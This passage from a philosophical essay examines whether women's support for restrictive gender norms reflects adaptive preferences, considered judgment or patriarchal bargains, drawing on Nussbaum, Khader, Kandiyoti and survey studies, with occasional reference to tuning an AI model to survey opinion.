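If the list decides which preferences count, whoever writes it has a great deal of power. Sen has declined to fix one because he thinks any list should stay open to revision, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains. In *Reasoning about well-being* (2006), the philosopher Alison Jaggar finds Nussbaum's methods of justifying the capabilities inadequate. According to the Diversity Reading List, a guide to readings in philosophy, she asks whether Nussbaum tacitly assumes a moral authority of her own. She also criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power.

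Both of Nussbaum's methods are open to this charge. The main one, which she takes from the philosopher John Rawls, is to compare a theory with our firmest moral judgements and adjust each until they fit together. But the result depends on whose judgements are used. The supporting method is to ask what people would want if they were informed, secure and free from intimidation. Somebody has to decide who meets those conditions, and Nussbaum acknowledges that they are closely related to the capabilities on the list. If a woman rejects an item while she is poor and frightened, her rejection does not count against it. A critic may suspect that any woman who rejects it will be judged to have been poor, frightened or badly informed.

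Nussbaum replies in part that she does give weight to what people want, and she places herself between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences alike, so on that view Jayamma's unequal wages should stay because she accepts them. What Nussbaum calls platonism treats people's wants as irrelevant to what is good for them, so it would not matter whether the women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the changes. Her own view gives desire a supporting role. Agreement among informed people from many cultures helps to show that her list of capabilities is right, and it makes political principles more likely to last. She also thinks that reaching out for something deserves respect because it is part of being human. If most people over a long period did not want the capabilities, she says, an important political reason for guaranteeing them would be gone.

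Nussbaum has changed the list in response to what people told her. At first she gave property rights little prominence, partly because she associated them with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. Women in India told her how much it mattered to hold land in their own names, and she concluded that she had been muddled. She added the capability to live in relation to animals and nature because Scandinavian participants insisted on it, though some South Asian participants thought it a romantic luxury. She keeps it but says the disagreement should lower confidence in it. These revisions show that she listens, but they do not remove Jaggar's worry, because Nussbaum still judged which objections should change the list.

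Nussbaum's better argument uses Elster's distinction between adaptation and learning. She finds that women who learn to read do not want to return to illiteracy, and that women who have learned to resist violence do not go back to accepting it. If wanting education were merely a habit, women who had gained it would adjust just as easily to losing it. She says that none of the stories she tells could plausibly run in reverse. This claim could have turned out false, so it supports her list with more than her own moral judgements.

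Nussbaum's evidence is selective, though. She draws mostly on women in self-help groups and government programmes, and admits that this gives her account an optimistic slant. She acknowledges that some women go back from jobs to the home, or from going unveiled to veiling, but says they rarely campaign to deny other women the choice. Iran is a difficult case for her, since some women there did appear to campaign for general restrictions. Nussbaum answers that they are very unlikely to have foreseen and wanted the repressive regime that followed. That may be true, but if she can always attribute support for a restriction to poor information, no example could count against her. Field experiments that compare the later answers of women who did and did not gain a job are a fairer test of her claim.

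Nussbaum also rejects the charge of paternalism. She argues that people oppose paternalism because they value choice, and that a society that values choice has to prevent majorities from taking away certain opportunities. A state can guarantee religious freedom without imposing a religion, even on people whose beliefs it thinks mistaken. She answers the complaint that talk of adaptive preferences is a colonial insult by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister. Writing in a British prison, he described how Indians had come to accept their place under British rule like good servants in a country house, and he saw recognising this as the beginning of independence.

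But Nehru belonged to the group he was describing. An outsider who says the same about Pakistani women, such as an American philosopher or a developer in California, lacks that standing, so her case has to rest on her reasons for thinking that women are entitled to education. The comparison with religious freedom gives her one such reason. It also bears on the fifth premise, which lets an assistant apply a majority's view to every woman, because we don't usually let 52 per cent of a congregation decide whether the rest may leave it.

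### Adaptation inside the capability approach

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that a theory based on opportunities does not entirely escape the problem that defeats satisfaction measures. If a group chooses its own list of capabilities by discussion or vote, members who have learned to expect little may leave off things they wrongly think unachievable. The democratic answer to Jaggar's objection therefore lets adaptive preferences influence which capabilities are listed.

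Robeyns's other concern is how to interpret a refusal. A woman may have a real opportunity but believe it is closed to her, or that someone like her ought not to take it. An observer who assumes her preferences are not adaptive will see her refusal as a free choice and respect it. In the Lahore case, the letter declining the place could come from a woman who has weighed both lives, or from one who has always assumed that degrees are for her brothers. The capability approach by default treats adults as agents who run their own lives, so it would respect the decision in either case.

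There is little evidence on how often this happens. Robeyns cites a study in which Tania Burchardt followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among the sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did so. These teenagers were free to choose, as Elster's check requires, but their choices still followed their disadvantages. Robeyns also quotes David Clark's assessment that research in poorer countries gives the adaptation argument only limited support. She warns scholars against both ignoring adaptation and finding it where there is none. Nussbaum's definition makes the second mistake easy, because it depends on whether someone rejects items on her list. Serene Khader, whose own definition refers to basic flourishing, has described how observers go wrong.

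For small projects, Robeyns recommends talking with the people concerned so that they can examine their own aspirations. Researchers cannot do this with a data set covering thousands of strangers, but they can check whether preferences differ systematically by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did. If women's support for a norm is much higher among those who have had the fewest opportunities, adaptation becomes a more likely explanation. But researchers still cannot tell from this pattern which women adapted, and Robeyns cautions that they cannot always remove the effect from the data. A developer who suspected that some of Pakistan's 52 per cent reflected adaptive preferences could not just subtract those responses and tune the model to the rest.

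## Poor judgment or poor options: the dispute over autonomy

Other feminist philosophers hesitate to set aside preferences that conflict with Nussbaum's list, as she does, because discounting what a grown woman says comes close to treating her as a child. They disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong when a woman endorses a restrictive norm. Her judgment may be impaired, she may be judging well among poor options, or she may simply hold a view that the philosopher dislikes. The fourth premise, that women formed their views in a way that gives those views authority, looks weak if their judgment is impaired and much stronger if it is not.

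### What autonomy requires

Philosophers usually put the question in terms of autonomy, which means governing oneself, or acting on motives and values that are one's own. Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three kinds of "hard case": a wife who defers to her husband in everything, a woman who unconsciously fits her wishes to oppressive conditions, and a woman who knowingly takes up a practice that others call oppressive, such as veiling. The cases are hard because feminists who agree that the conditions are unjust still disagree about whether the woman is autonomous.

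The philosopher Thomas Hill created the best-known example of a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. He does not defer to her on other matters in return. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems perfectly content. The table shows how four accounts of autonomy apply to her and to a woman who veils because she judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

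| What autonomy requires | The deferential wife | The woman who veils for the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Uma Narayan: being a normal adult with no serious impairment, whom nobody is literally coercing | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harry Frankfurt: identifying wholeheartedly with one's preference | Autonomous, since she has no doubts | Doubtful, if she resents part of the deal |
| Strong substantive theories: preferences whose content passes a moral test | Not autonomous | Depends on whether veiling counts as subservience |
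| Marina Oshana: real power over the important decisions in one's life | Not autonomous, if her husband holds that power | Not autonomous, if the men of her family hold it |

Frankfurt's account has the awkward result that a woman counts as more autonomous the more completely she has absorbed her subordination, and as less autonomous if she sees the costs and complains about them. Strong substantive theories avoid this by ruling out a preference for subservience, however carefully the woman reasoned her way to it. But a philosopher who does that has already judged the preference to be bad, and calling the woman non-autonomous only adds a judgment about her to the one about the norm.

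### Bargains with open eyes

Narayan developed her permissive account in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), partly from the case of the Sufi Pirzadi, a Muslim community in India whose women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. These women acknowledge that seclusion limits their schooling and movement and makes them depend on men. They also know its benefits, which include a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, points out that the women in Narayan's example depend partly on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity, so a reformer who closed the shrine would make them poorer.

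Narayan rejects the picture of such women as prisoners, who veil only because men force them to, or as dupes, who accept the norm completely and see nothing wrong with it. The Pirzadi women are making what the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti called a patriarchal bargain, and they understand its terms.

Narayan's test suits her purpose, which is to limit when a state may interfere with voluntary choices. Few people would want officials to overrule every decision made under social pressure. The test gives less support to the fourth premise, because a Pirzadi woman who freely accepts her bargain has shown that she prefers it to the alternatives open to her, but she may still think those alternatives are unfairly few. Her neighbours and government can respect her choice without concluding that she approves of the limits on it.

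Narayan also accuses Western feminists of exaggerating constraint and playing down choice in other cultures, and doing the reverse at home (quoted in Lemay 2020, *Erreur de diagnostic*). Lemay gives two examples of possible adaptive preferences: a Western woman who, to meet an ideal of beauty, has cosmetic surgery that may damage her health, and an Asian woman who goes short of food because she thinks she deserves less than her husband. Anyone who regards the surgery as a free choice but the hunger as a delusion should be able to explain the difference.

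Ordinary people may be less prone to this double standard than those Narayan criticizes. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues (2024) gave people a short story about a woman who endures domestic violence, and varied the culture in which it was set. They asked about the woman's attitudes, the right course of action and who was to blame. Changing the culture had no effect on the answers. Respondents often thought the woman had adapted to the abuse, but they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and true to who she was, whereas many theorists treat adapting as a way of losing autonomy.

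Public opinion cannot settle whether such a woman is autonomous, and a short story conveys little of what it is like to live with a violent man. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024) note in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy* that the limitations of such stories have increased philosophers' interest in other methods. Still, some respondents blamed the woman herself, and the answers varied with the respondent's gender and politics. The blame should worry people who share Narayan's view, because insisting that a woman chose freely protects her from interference but can also encourage people to hold her responsible for what her husband does.

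### Choosing from a bad menu

Harriet Baber goes further than Narayan. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she denies that most of the women in this literature have adapted their preferences at all. She separates desire from preference. On her reading, critics of utilitarianism such as Nussbaum treat a desire as something a person feels, like a craving. A preference, for Baber, is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information. A student who takes Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer Sanskrit, if she would have chosen it had she known about it. On this view, a woman can stop longing for something and still prefer it.

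Baber applies this to Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker who did not protest about her low pay. She supposes that Jayamma ranks the possibilities as follows:

1. a better job, with no feelings of frustration
2. her present bad job, with no feelings of frustration
3. her present bad job, with feelings of frustration

Jayamma had no better job available, so not fretting was the best she could do. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She preferred a home without beatings to one with occasional beatings, and preferred either to life on the street. She believed, with good reason, that the beatings and the street were her only options, because custom was against her parents' family taking her back. When they did take her back, she left her husband, and she may have ranked the three outcomes the same way throughout.

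Baber does believe that preferences sometimes adapt, as in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery that gave Stockholm syndrome its name. Bank employees held hostage became attached to the robbers, and one begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. The hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, demanded clean water once they believed they could get it, and Baber thinks they probably never preferred dirty water.

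If Baber is right, utilitarianism handles these cases well, since poor women are badly off because their preferences go unmet, and the remedy is to satisfy those preferences. She wants aid agencies to provide money, roads, reliable electricity and decent policing, and to drop programmes meant to raise women's consciousness. She finds talk of deformed preferences patronising, and says she has had a tough life herself and would resent the diagnosis.

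Baber also doubts that survey answers on wife-beating express women's values. She suspects that many women hear the question as one about what the local rules allow. A woman who has known only one code of conduct has little reason to distinguish what it permits from what is right. In a study of seven African countries that Baber cites, the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating were schooling and household wealth, which acquaint women with other ways of living. In many of the countries, women who worked for pay were at least as likely to accept wife-beating as women who did not.

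These patterns fit Baber's reading, but they also fit a simpler one, in which educated women understand the question the same way everyone else does and disagree with the norm more often. Baber's account of preference has a similar gap. She can say what Vasanti preferred all along because Vasanti later got a better option and took it. If a woman never gets a better option, Baber has to guess what that woman would choose with full information, and an outsider's guess is open to much the same suspicion as Nussbaum's list. Baber accepts that some women might know all the alternatives and still prefer a code that subordinates them.

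Baber's argument nevertheless creates a problem for a developer who tunes a model to women's survey answers out of respect for what women want. She argues that when a woman agrees with a norm, she can be reporting the rules or coping with them, and her preferences may conflict with the norm.

### Whether adaptation is the problem

Narayan and Baber dispute how often women's judgment has gone wrong. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, the philosopher Dale Dorsey (2018) accepts that some adaptive preferences are troubling but denies that they are troubling because they are adaptive.

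Imagine two undernourished women who each believe that they deserve less food than their husbands. One came to believe it through years of scarcity. The other lives in a prosperous house, and a preacher persuaded her. It is hard to see why the first woman's belief should carry less weight than the second's. Whatever is wrong with the belief seems to be the same in both cases, so the history of scarcity does not explain it.

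Some philosophers still trace what is wrong with adaptive preferences to how the person's mind works. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a reply to Dorsey, offers a psychological and semantic account of why such preferences are irrational. Donald Bruckner had already argued, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal determines which ones are. A woman who realises that she stopped wanting a degree because she could not have one, and is content with the life she now wants, would seem to meet this test. The deferential wife would seem to meet it too, so Bruckner faces the same difficulty as Frankfurt.

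Dorsey's argument weakens the usual objection to the fourth premise, because showing that women adapted to their circumstances no longer shows that their views lack authority. But critics can still object to the premise on the grounds that a norm harms the women who live under it.

### Khader's definition

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) puts most of the weight on that harm. The philosopher Ann Cudd, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out Khader's definition. An inappropriately adaptive preference meets three conditions:

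1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
2. She formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

Khader's definition of adaptive preferences does not mention autonomy, and it drops Elster's requirement that the preference form unconsciously. A woman can therefore have an adaptive preference after careful and rational thought. Khader also does not claim that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she wants to avoid portraying women as mere products of their circumstances.

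Khader leaves autonomy out of her account of adaptive preferences partly because of the remedy it would suggest. If a woman's problem is a lack of autonomy, the obvious response is to try to change her, by teaching her to reflect or urging her to give up her values. Khader thinks the problem is usually deprivation, and that a development agency should address that first.

Khader gave another reason in 2020. Feminists use the idea of autonomy partly to limit paternalism, since people's ability to run their own lives is generally why we leave them alone. Some theories, including Oshana's, make decent social conditions part of autonomy. An oppressed woman then lacks autonomy by definition, however well she thinks, and loses her protection against interference because other people are oppressing her. Khader argues that overriding such women often makes things worse. It can cost them income they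 depend on and reinforce the prejudice that they judge their own interests poorly. It also silences objections that might have shown the reformers what was wrong with their plan.

Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what these women are like from premises about how we ought to treat them. It may be wrong or useless to tell a woman to abandon her culture, but that doesn't show that she is autonomous. Khader's later article gives an answer of sorts, treating autonomy as a technical term that philosophers created for certain purposes, so that they should choose the conception that serves those purposes well. That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it leaves open whether some women's judgment has suffered. Khader's definition has the advantage that nobody needs to settle this question before offering help.

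### The three conditions at one meal

A woman in a poor village might eat after her husband and sons, take less than they do, and say that this is right because men deserve more. She resembles the woman in the example Lemay takes from Sen.

If a woman who prefers to eat last is undernourished as a result, her preference conflicts with basic flourishing on any plausible account of a good life. If plenty of food is left for her, eating last is only a custom, perhaps an unfair one, and her preference is not adaptive. Khader warns outsiders against "confusing difference with deprivation", or treating an unfamiliar way of living well as a failure to live well.

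Her preference easily meets the condition about how it was formed, because the household is short of food, she has no income, and she grew up watching her mother do the same. But most of her other preferences, including sensible ones, took shape in the same household, so this condition does little to separate good preferences from bad. It is mainly useful for drawing attention to what needs changing, such as the household's income.

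The remaining condition requires a prediction, perhaps that she would take a full share if the family had more food and she had talked with other women about why she takes less. An outsider first has to rule out two other explanations. There may be only enough food to keep the family's one wage-earner fit for work. In that case she doesn't prefer hunger, and an outsider who tries to correct her beliefs is mistaking a shortage for a state of mind, which Khader calls "psychologizing the structural". Or she may be giving up food to keep the goodwill of a mother-in-law who protects her from something worse. An outsider who overlooks this is, in Khader's terms, misidentifying an imposed trade-off. The economist Bina Agarwal has questioned Sen's example on similar grounds, arguing that women who comply may lack options rather than a sense of their own interests.

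Her preference therefore counts as adaptive if she is undernourished, would still take less if there were enough for everyone, and might come to think differently. An outsider who has only watched her eat, or only recorded her opinion that men deserve more, does not know whether any of these conditions holds.

Khader's method for finding out, which she calls deliberative perfectionism, relies on conversation. The outsiders bring a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, and the women help define it by describing what a good life would be for them and what stands in its way. Together they decide what to change and how. Khader expects them to find common ground because people with such preferences rarely neglect their own good in every respect. A woman who eats last may still argue fiercely for her daughters' schooling, and a project can build on that. Where her choice turns out to be a rational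 response to bad conditions, Khader recommends changing the conditions and leaving the preference alone. Cudd reasonably asks, as Baber would, why anyone should then call the preference adaptive, when the woman has merely made a choice under bad conditions.

Khader's definition gives uneven results across the norms in the surveys. A woman's acceptance of her own beatings clearly conflicts with basic flourishing. It is less clear that a university degree is part of a minimally good life, so a Pakistani woman who thinks she can do without one may fall outside the definition, although Nussbaum's list includes education. Cudd suggests that Khader could also consider the harm a preference does to others when it helps sustain an oppressive arrangement. The definition seems to need this addition to cover agreement that men should have the first claim on jobs.

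### Respect, and what the preference consists of

Khader would not force anybody to eat, but the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that a definition like Khader's can still be disrespectful. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), she distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions, and Nussbaum's theory provides it by guaranteeing opportunities that people may decline. Secondary recognition respect means treating each person as an authority on her own good, whose idea of a good life might be correct.

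Terlazzo argues that a state that adopts an official account of what makes a life fully human fails to show secondary recognition respect to citizens who disagree with it. In effect, it divides citizens into those who understand their own good and those who do not. She allows private individuals to think their neighbours mistaken because individuals have freedom of conscience, but states have no conscience to exercise and have obligations to all their citizens. She extends the criticism to Khader, whose account also relies on an objective idea of flourishing.

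The objection is weaker against Khader than against Nussbaum, since Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and lets the women fill it in. Its force also depends on how deeply a person holds the preference. Terlazzo concedes that not every adaptive preference is one of a person's most considered convictions. A woman who goes hungry because she has never thought about it has little cause to feel insulted when someone raises the subject, but she would have more if self-denial were central to her idea of a good life. Terlazzo also accepts that a state's other duties may sometimes matter more, as when post-war Germany had to protect people threatened by neo-Nazis. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), she offers her own definition, which aims to show both kinds of respect.

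Terlazzo's point about depth suggests that "preference" is too broad a term. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) broadly supports Khader's approach but proposes replacing the word with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". The woman who eats last could be in any of these states, and each calls for a different response. If she believes that women's bodies need very little food, a nurse can tell her otherwise. If she chooses a small portion because there is not enough to go round, the household needs more food. If she has lost the desire for more, the desire may return when there is more food. If she values self-denial as part of being a good wife, more food and better information may not change how she eats.

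The article's main warning is that an outsider who tries to change a person's values may cause her lasting distress and leave her less able to act, because values are central to her sense of who she is. Some are sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to weigh against anything else. Even deliberating about a sacred value violates it. This is a serious difficulty for Khader, because deliberation was supposed to be the respectful alternative to pressure.

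### Religious conviction

All these difficulties arise together when a woman endorses a restrictive norm because she believes that God requires it. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied such women in Cairo in the 1990s for *Politics of Piety* (2005). They met in mosques to study scripture and to train themselves in virtues such as modesty and patience. They came from many social backgrounds, and some had degrees and jobs. Many saw the veil as a way to become modest, much as a pianist becomes skilled by practising, and not just as a sign of modesty they already had. Mahmood concluded that feminists go wrong when they look for agency only in women's resistance to norms, because women can also exercise agency by working to live up to them. This could even involve defying a husband, as when one woman kept attending religious lessons against her husband's wishes, arguing that her duty to God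 came before her duty to him.

Khader's definition mostly does not cover these women. Modest dress does not obviously conflict with basic flourishing, and women who have studied a norm this closely are unlikely to drop it after a discussion with an aid worker. A devout woman who believes that she must submit to beatings is a harder case. Her flourishing is plainly at stake, but she may never be open to persuasion, and Khader admits that people who persistently do not prefer flourishing are difficult for her theory. Lemay reads Mahmood's work as a challenge to the idea of a cross-cultural standard of well-being, and defends a weak form of that idea which she thinks can avoid imperialism. Mahmood's evidence does support the fourth premise for the women she studied, who formed their views more carefully than most people do. But they had sought out religious instruction, so they are a poor guide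 to how the average Egyptian woman came to think that men should have the first claim on jobs. Even the most carefully formed of their convictions is about what God asks of believers, and a neighbor may not share that belief.

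## Patriarchal bargains: support for restrictive norms as a strategy

In a patriarchal bargain, a woman supports male-dominated rules in return for the security or status they give her. Narayan saw such a bargain among the Pirzadi women. In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, Kandiyoti (1988) used this idea to argue that women openly resist men's demands in some places and help to enforce them in others because different systems of male authority offer women different terms.

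### Two sets of terms

Kandiyoti, who had taught and done research in Turkey, was shocked by what she read about farming projects in sub-Saharan Africa. Planners gave land and credit to men on the assumption that their wives would work for nothing, and many wives refused. On a rice scheme in Gambia, husbands had to pay their wives wages or lend them an irrigated plot. In the rainy season, the men could get their wives' help only on days when the women were not growing their own rice. On the Mwea scheme in Kenya, which left women with no plots of their own and no control over men's earnings, wives commonly deserted their husbands.

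In the systems Kandiyoti describes, a man may have several wives and does fairly little to support each of them. A wife usually pays for her own upkeep and her children's, including their schooling, so she would lose much and gain little by depending on her husband. Where husbands offered more, women sometimes accepted dependence. Yoruba women in Lagos welcomed Christian marriage because they expected more protection from it. Men in Zambia resisted a modern form of marriage because it gave them heavier obligations.

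Kandiyoti calls the contrasting system classic patriarchy, and finds its clearest form in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia. Families marry a girl off very young into a household headed by her husband's father. There she ranks below all the men and below the older women, especially her mother-in-law. Her dowry goes to her husband's kin, and she normally gets no share of her father's property. A Muslim woman who insists on her inheritance risks losing the goodwill of her brothers, who are her only refuge if her husband mistreats or divorces her. She earns a place in the family by having sons. When they marry, she gains authority over their wives, and the sons support her in old age.

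A woman therefore endures the hardship first and benefits decades later. By then she has reason to defend the rule that young wives must obey. She also has reason to discourage romance between her son and his bride, because she depends on his putting her first.

The system rests on men controlling land, animals or other family property. Sons leave home early when their families become poor or they can earn a living elsewhere. Their wives escape the mother-in-law, but she has already served her own years as a young bride and now gets nothing in return. Kandiyoti cites the anthropologist Margery Wolf, who found that Chinese women's suicide rates had been highest among the young, especially new brides, but rose sharply among women over 45 after the 1930s. Wolf linked the change to sons' new freedom to choose their own wives.

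Women in this position may defend the old rules harder than before, because nobody has offered them anything better. They press men for the protection men owe them, and behave irreproachably to keep their own claim to it. A woman forced by poverty to work outside the home may start to veil to show that she still deserves protection. Kandiyoti interprets Iranian women's support for Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the country after its 1979 revolution, in the same way. His call to keep women at home carried an implicit promise that men would take more responsibility for them. Nussbaum thought it unlikely that such women had foreseen the repression that followed, but on Kandiyoti's account, some could have expected restrictions and judged them a fair exchange for men's protection.

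### Telling a bargain from an adaptive preference

Kandiyoti treats strategy and adaptation as compatible. She thinks that the prospect of inheriting authority leads women to internalise the system thoroughly, and that bargains shape unconscious parts of a woman's sense of herself. A woman may come to believe in norms she first supported for strategic reasons. Still, the two explanations imply different things about who supports a norm and when.

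| | If support is a bargain | If support is an adaptive preference |
|---|---|---|
| Age and marriage | Strongest among women who collect the returns, such as mothers of married sons | Strongest among women with the fewest options, such as young brides |
| Earning power | Stronger among women who depend on a husband's income | Stronger among women who have never had a chance to earn |
| A better option appears | Falls once women can rely on the option | Falls, perhaps slowly, as women learn to want more |
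| Men stop providing | Hardens, as women try to hold men to their side | Weakens or stays the same, as women learn to expect less from men |

Women's age and their behaviour when men stop providing are the most useful tests of whether they support restrictive norms as a strategy or because they have adapted to having few options. Earning power is a poor test because a wife with no income depends on her husband and also has few other options, so either explanation could account for her support. The largest survey study is mainly about earning power, which limits its use here.

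### Job prospects and fundamentalist views

Lisa Blaydes and Drew Linzer (2008), in *The Political Economy of Women's Support for Fundamentalist Islam*, start from the idea that women look to either marriage or a job for financial security. They argue that marriage matters more where women have poor job prospects, and that conservative views help a woman marry because some men insist on them and the rest will accept them. They tested this using World Values Survey responses from more than 21,000 Muslims in 18 countries.

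Blaydes and Linzer fitted a latent class model to answers to sixteen questions on gender norms, political Islam and personal religiosity. Such a model assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. About a third of the respondents fell into a group they call fundamentalist, whose views favour inequality between the sexes. Among women, lack of economic opportunity predicted membership in this group better than social class did. Fundamentalist views among women were also most common in poor countries and in countries where women earned much less than men.

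A bargain would produce this pattern, but other explanations fit too. The model counts a woman as lacking opportunity if she is unemployed or a housewife, so it does not distinguish a woman who cannot find work from one who believes wives should not work. The second woman's views may be why she has no job. Blaydes and Linzer acknowledge that conservative women may be less inclined to look for work once they marry. They reply that this does not explain why the women were conservative to begin with, or why the pattern should vary with education or a country's wage gap. But a strict upbringing could explain both the views and the lack of a job, and norms that keep women at home could also widen the wage gap.

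The model also does not adjust for differences between countries, because the researchers wanted "fundamentalist" to mean the same thing everywhere. Some of the apparent difference between housewives and employed women may therefore be a difference between countries. A small group of highly educated fundamentalist women also does not fit the explanation, since they are unlikely to have poor job prospects. Blaydes and Linzer suggest looking at other motives, such as opposition to authoritarian government or to globalisation.

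### American women against the Equal Rights Amendment

The Equal Rights Amendment would have put equality between the sexes into the United States Constitution. Congress approved it in 1972, but it was still three states short of ratification at the 1982 deadline. As in the earlier fight over the vote, women organised much of the opposition. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, named her campaign STOP ERA, with STOP standing for "Stop Taking Our Privileges". One privilege she defended was a husband's legal duty to support his wife and children.

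Webster, Hughes and Baldwin (1982), in *Activists For and Against the Equal Rights Amendment*, compared women who opposed the amendment with women who supported it. Two other researchers had surveyed the opponents, 154 of the roughly 2,500 women at a Texas legislative hearing in 1975. The supporters were 42 people at a planning rally in Oklahoma, who answered many of the same questions.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
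|---|---|---|
| Full-time housewife | 70% | 10% |
| Employed, full-time or part-time | 27% | 76% |
| Married or widowed | 84% | 50% |
| College graduate | 16% | 70% |
| Over 45 | 44% | 25% |
| Fundamentalist Protestant | 66% | 2% |
| Religion "very important" | 92% | 26% |

Work, marriage and age all differ as a bargain predicts. A housewife of fifty had given up decades of earnings in return for her husband's support, and she had the most to lose if the law stopped requiring him to provide it. But the religious differences are at least as large, and since the study did not adjust for one factor when examining another, we can't tell whether the opponents were defending their income or their faith. The samples are also weak. The Texas interviewers picked women who looked representative in age and style of dress, and activists may differ from women who stayed at home and only gave their opinion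 to a pollster. The questions were also worded so that conservatives could agree with most of them. Supporters complained about this, and Webster and colleagues think the wording may have exaggerated the gap in political and religious views.

Webster and colleagues suggest that the issue may have been more emotional than practical for the opponents, but that seems wrong about women whose only income was their husband's. *Debating the Fate of the Homemaker*, a later history, draws on pamphlets, press coverage and arguments put to Congress, and treats the dispute as one about how housewives could be financially secure. It concludes that the opponents won an empty victory, because the economy was already undermining the wage that let one man support a family. Kandiyoti draws on a similar account by Barbara Ehrenreich, in which American men had been leaving the breadwinner role since the 1950s.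 Some women responded by seeking equal pay, others by trying "to bind men more tightly to them".

This is the best support for the prediction that women defend a bargain harder as it weakens, although it rests on historians' interpretation rather than a measured change in opinion. The economist Goldin (2023) adds in *Why Women Won* that marital status, employment, region and religion divided American women far more than they divided men. We would expect a bargain to divide women by marital status and employment, but the divisions by region and religion may reflect conviction.

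### Worse terms and freer views in Oman

Al-Shafaee, Field and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Patriarchy*, describe a harder case for Kandiyoti. They surveyed 1,538 women aged 25 to 50 in eight Omani villages in 2007 and 2009, of whom 27 per cent had married a first cousin. Women who marry cousins may come from more conservative families, so comparing them directly with other women would mislead. The researchers instead compared women by how many male cousins of a suitable age they had relative to female cousins, which is close to chance. Each extra male cousin lowered a woman's probability of marrying someone other than a first cousin by about five percentage points.

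Marrying outside this circle made women's circumstances worse. It made them about 20 percentage points more likely to marry by age sixteen and about 20 points less likely to finish school. Their husbands had less education and earned less, and the women were no more likely to have a job. Yet their views on jobs, politics, business and university became more egalitarian by 0.7 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but only about half the sample answered three of the four questions. These women also saw their parents and in-laws much less often. Al-Shafaee and colleagues conclude that closed family circles preserve traditional views, partly by limiting what women hear and partly by giving them more to lose by disagreeing.

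This result counts against a simple version of either explanation. Women's views became less restrictive without any gain in earning power, and women with less schooling did not adapt by wanting less. A defender of Kandiyoti can answer that cousin marriage was the better bargain, since it brought later marriage, a better-off husband and perhaps kinder in-laws, and that women who got more from the system supported it more. Avoiding a quarrel with one's whole family at once is also a strategy. But if women's views depend mainly on whom they talk to, the women need not be bargaining.

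The survey also doesn't show the expected difference by age. Women born around 1960 averaged about one year of schooling and women born around 1985 averaged eleven, but their views on gender were about equally conservative. The older women should have supported the norms more, because they had less education and were closer to having a mother-in-law's authority. The questions were about jobs, university and leadership, though, whereas Kandiyoti's older women gain mainly from rules inside the household.

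### Earning more and keeping the role

If women support restrictions because they depend on men, having their own income should weaken that support. Microcredit programmes, which offer small loans mainly to poor women, seem to test this. In the economist Naila Kabeer's 2001 study of borrowers in rural Bangladesh, some women used their new income to withdraw from wage work outside the home. Khader's 2014 essay on microcredit discusses clients who became better off while continuing to play subordinate roles, or by playing them more fully.

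Kandiyoti explains this by noting that in much of the region she describes, keeping women at home signals a family's standing, so women hold to the practice even when it costs them money. The lacemakers of Narsapur in India produced for the world market but saw themselves as housewives who could not work outside the home, which made them easier to exploit. Such a woman may use a loan to afford seclusion rather than to escape it. Interviews and field studies like these can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether the loan caused it.

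### When the explanation fits everything

The microcredit cases also show a weakness in Kandiyoti's approach, which can explain any result and so is not supported by any of them. On this approach, if a woman's support for a norm falls when she earns money, she has found a better bargain, and if it rises, she has used the money to gain status. Old women who support the norm are enjoying its benefits, and young women who support it are seeking security. The approach could just as easily explain Baber's African evidence that women in paid work were often no more likely to reject wife-beating.

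The remedy is to specify the terms of the bargain before looking at the answers. Kandiyoti does this when she compares regions, using who pays for the children's upkeep to help explain whether wives resist. A researcher could do the same within one country by recording who owns the house, whether a woman has grown sons and whether her brothers would take her back, and then predicting her answers.

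A strategic reading may also miss sincere belief. *Economic Precarity & Cultural Persistence* considers whether insecure people conform because it benefits them or because insecurity makes them sincerely want to conform. *The Global Islamic Revival* describes believers who give up material rewards for the sake of eternal life, which it calls "the paradise premium". Turkey may be an example. Lu and Yurdakul (2026) found that after the government repealed a headscarf ban in 2013, more veiled women took public-sector jobs, and some of them left self-employment or unpaid family work to do so. Before the repeal, some women had apparently accepted worse work rather than uncover their hair. They may have done so out of faith, or because they would have lost their family's support by uncovering, and employment figures cannot distinguish the two.

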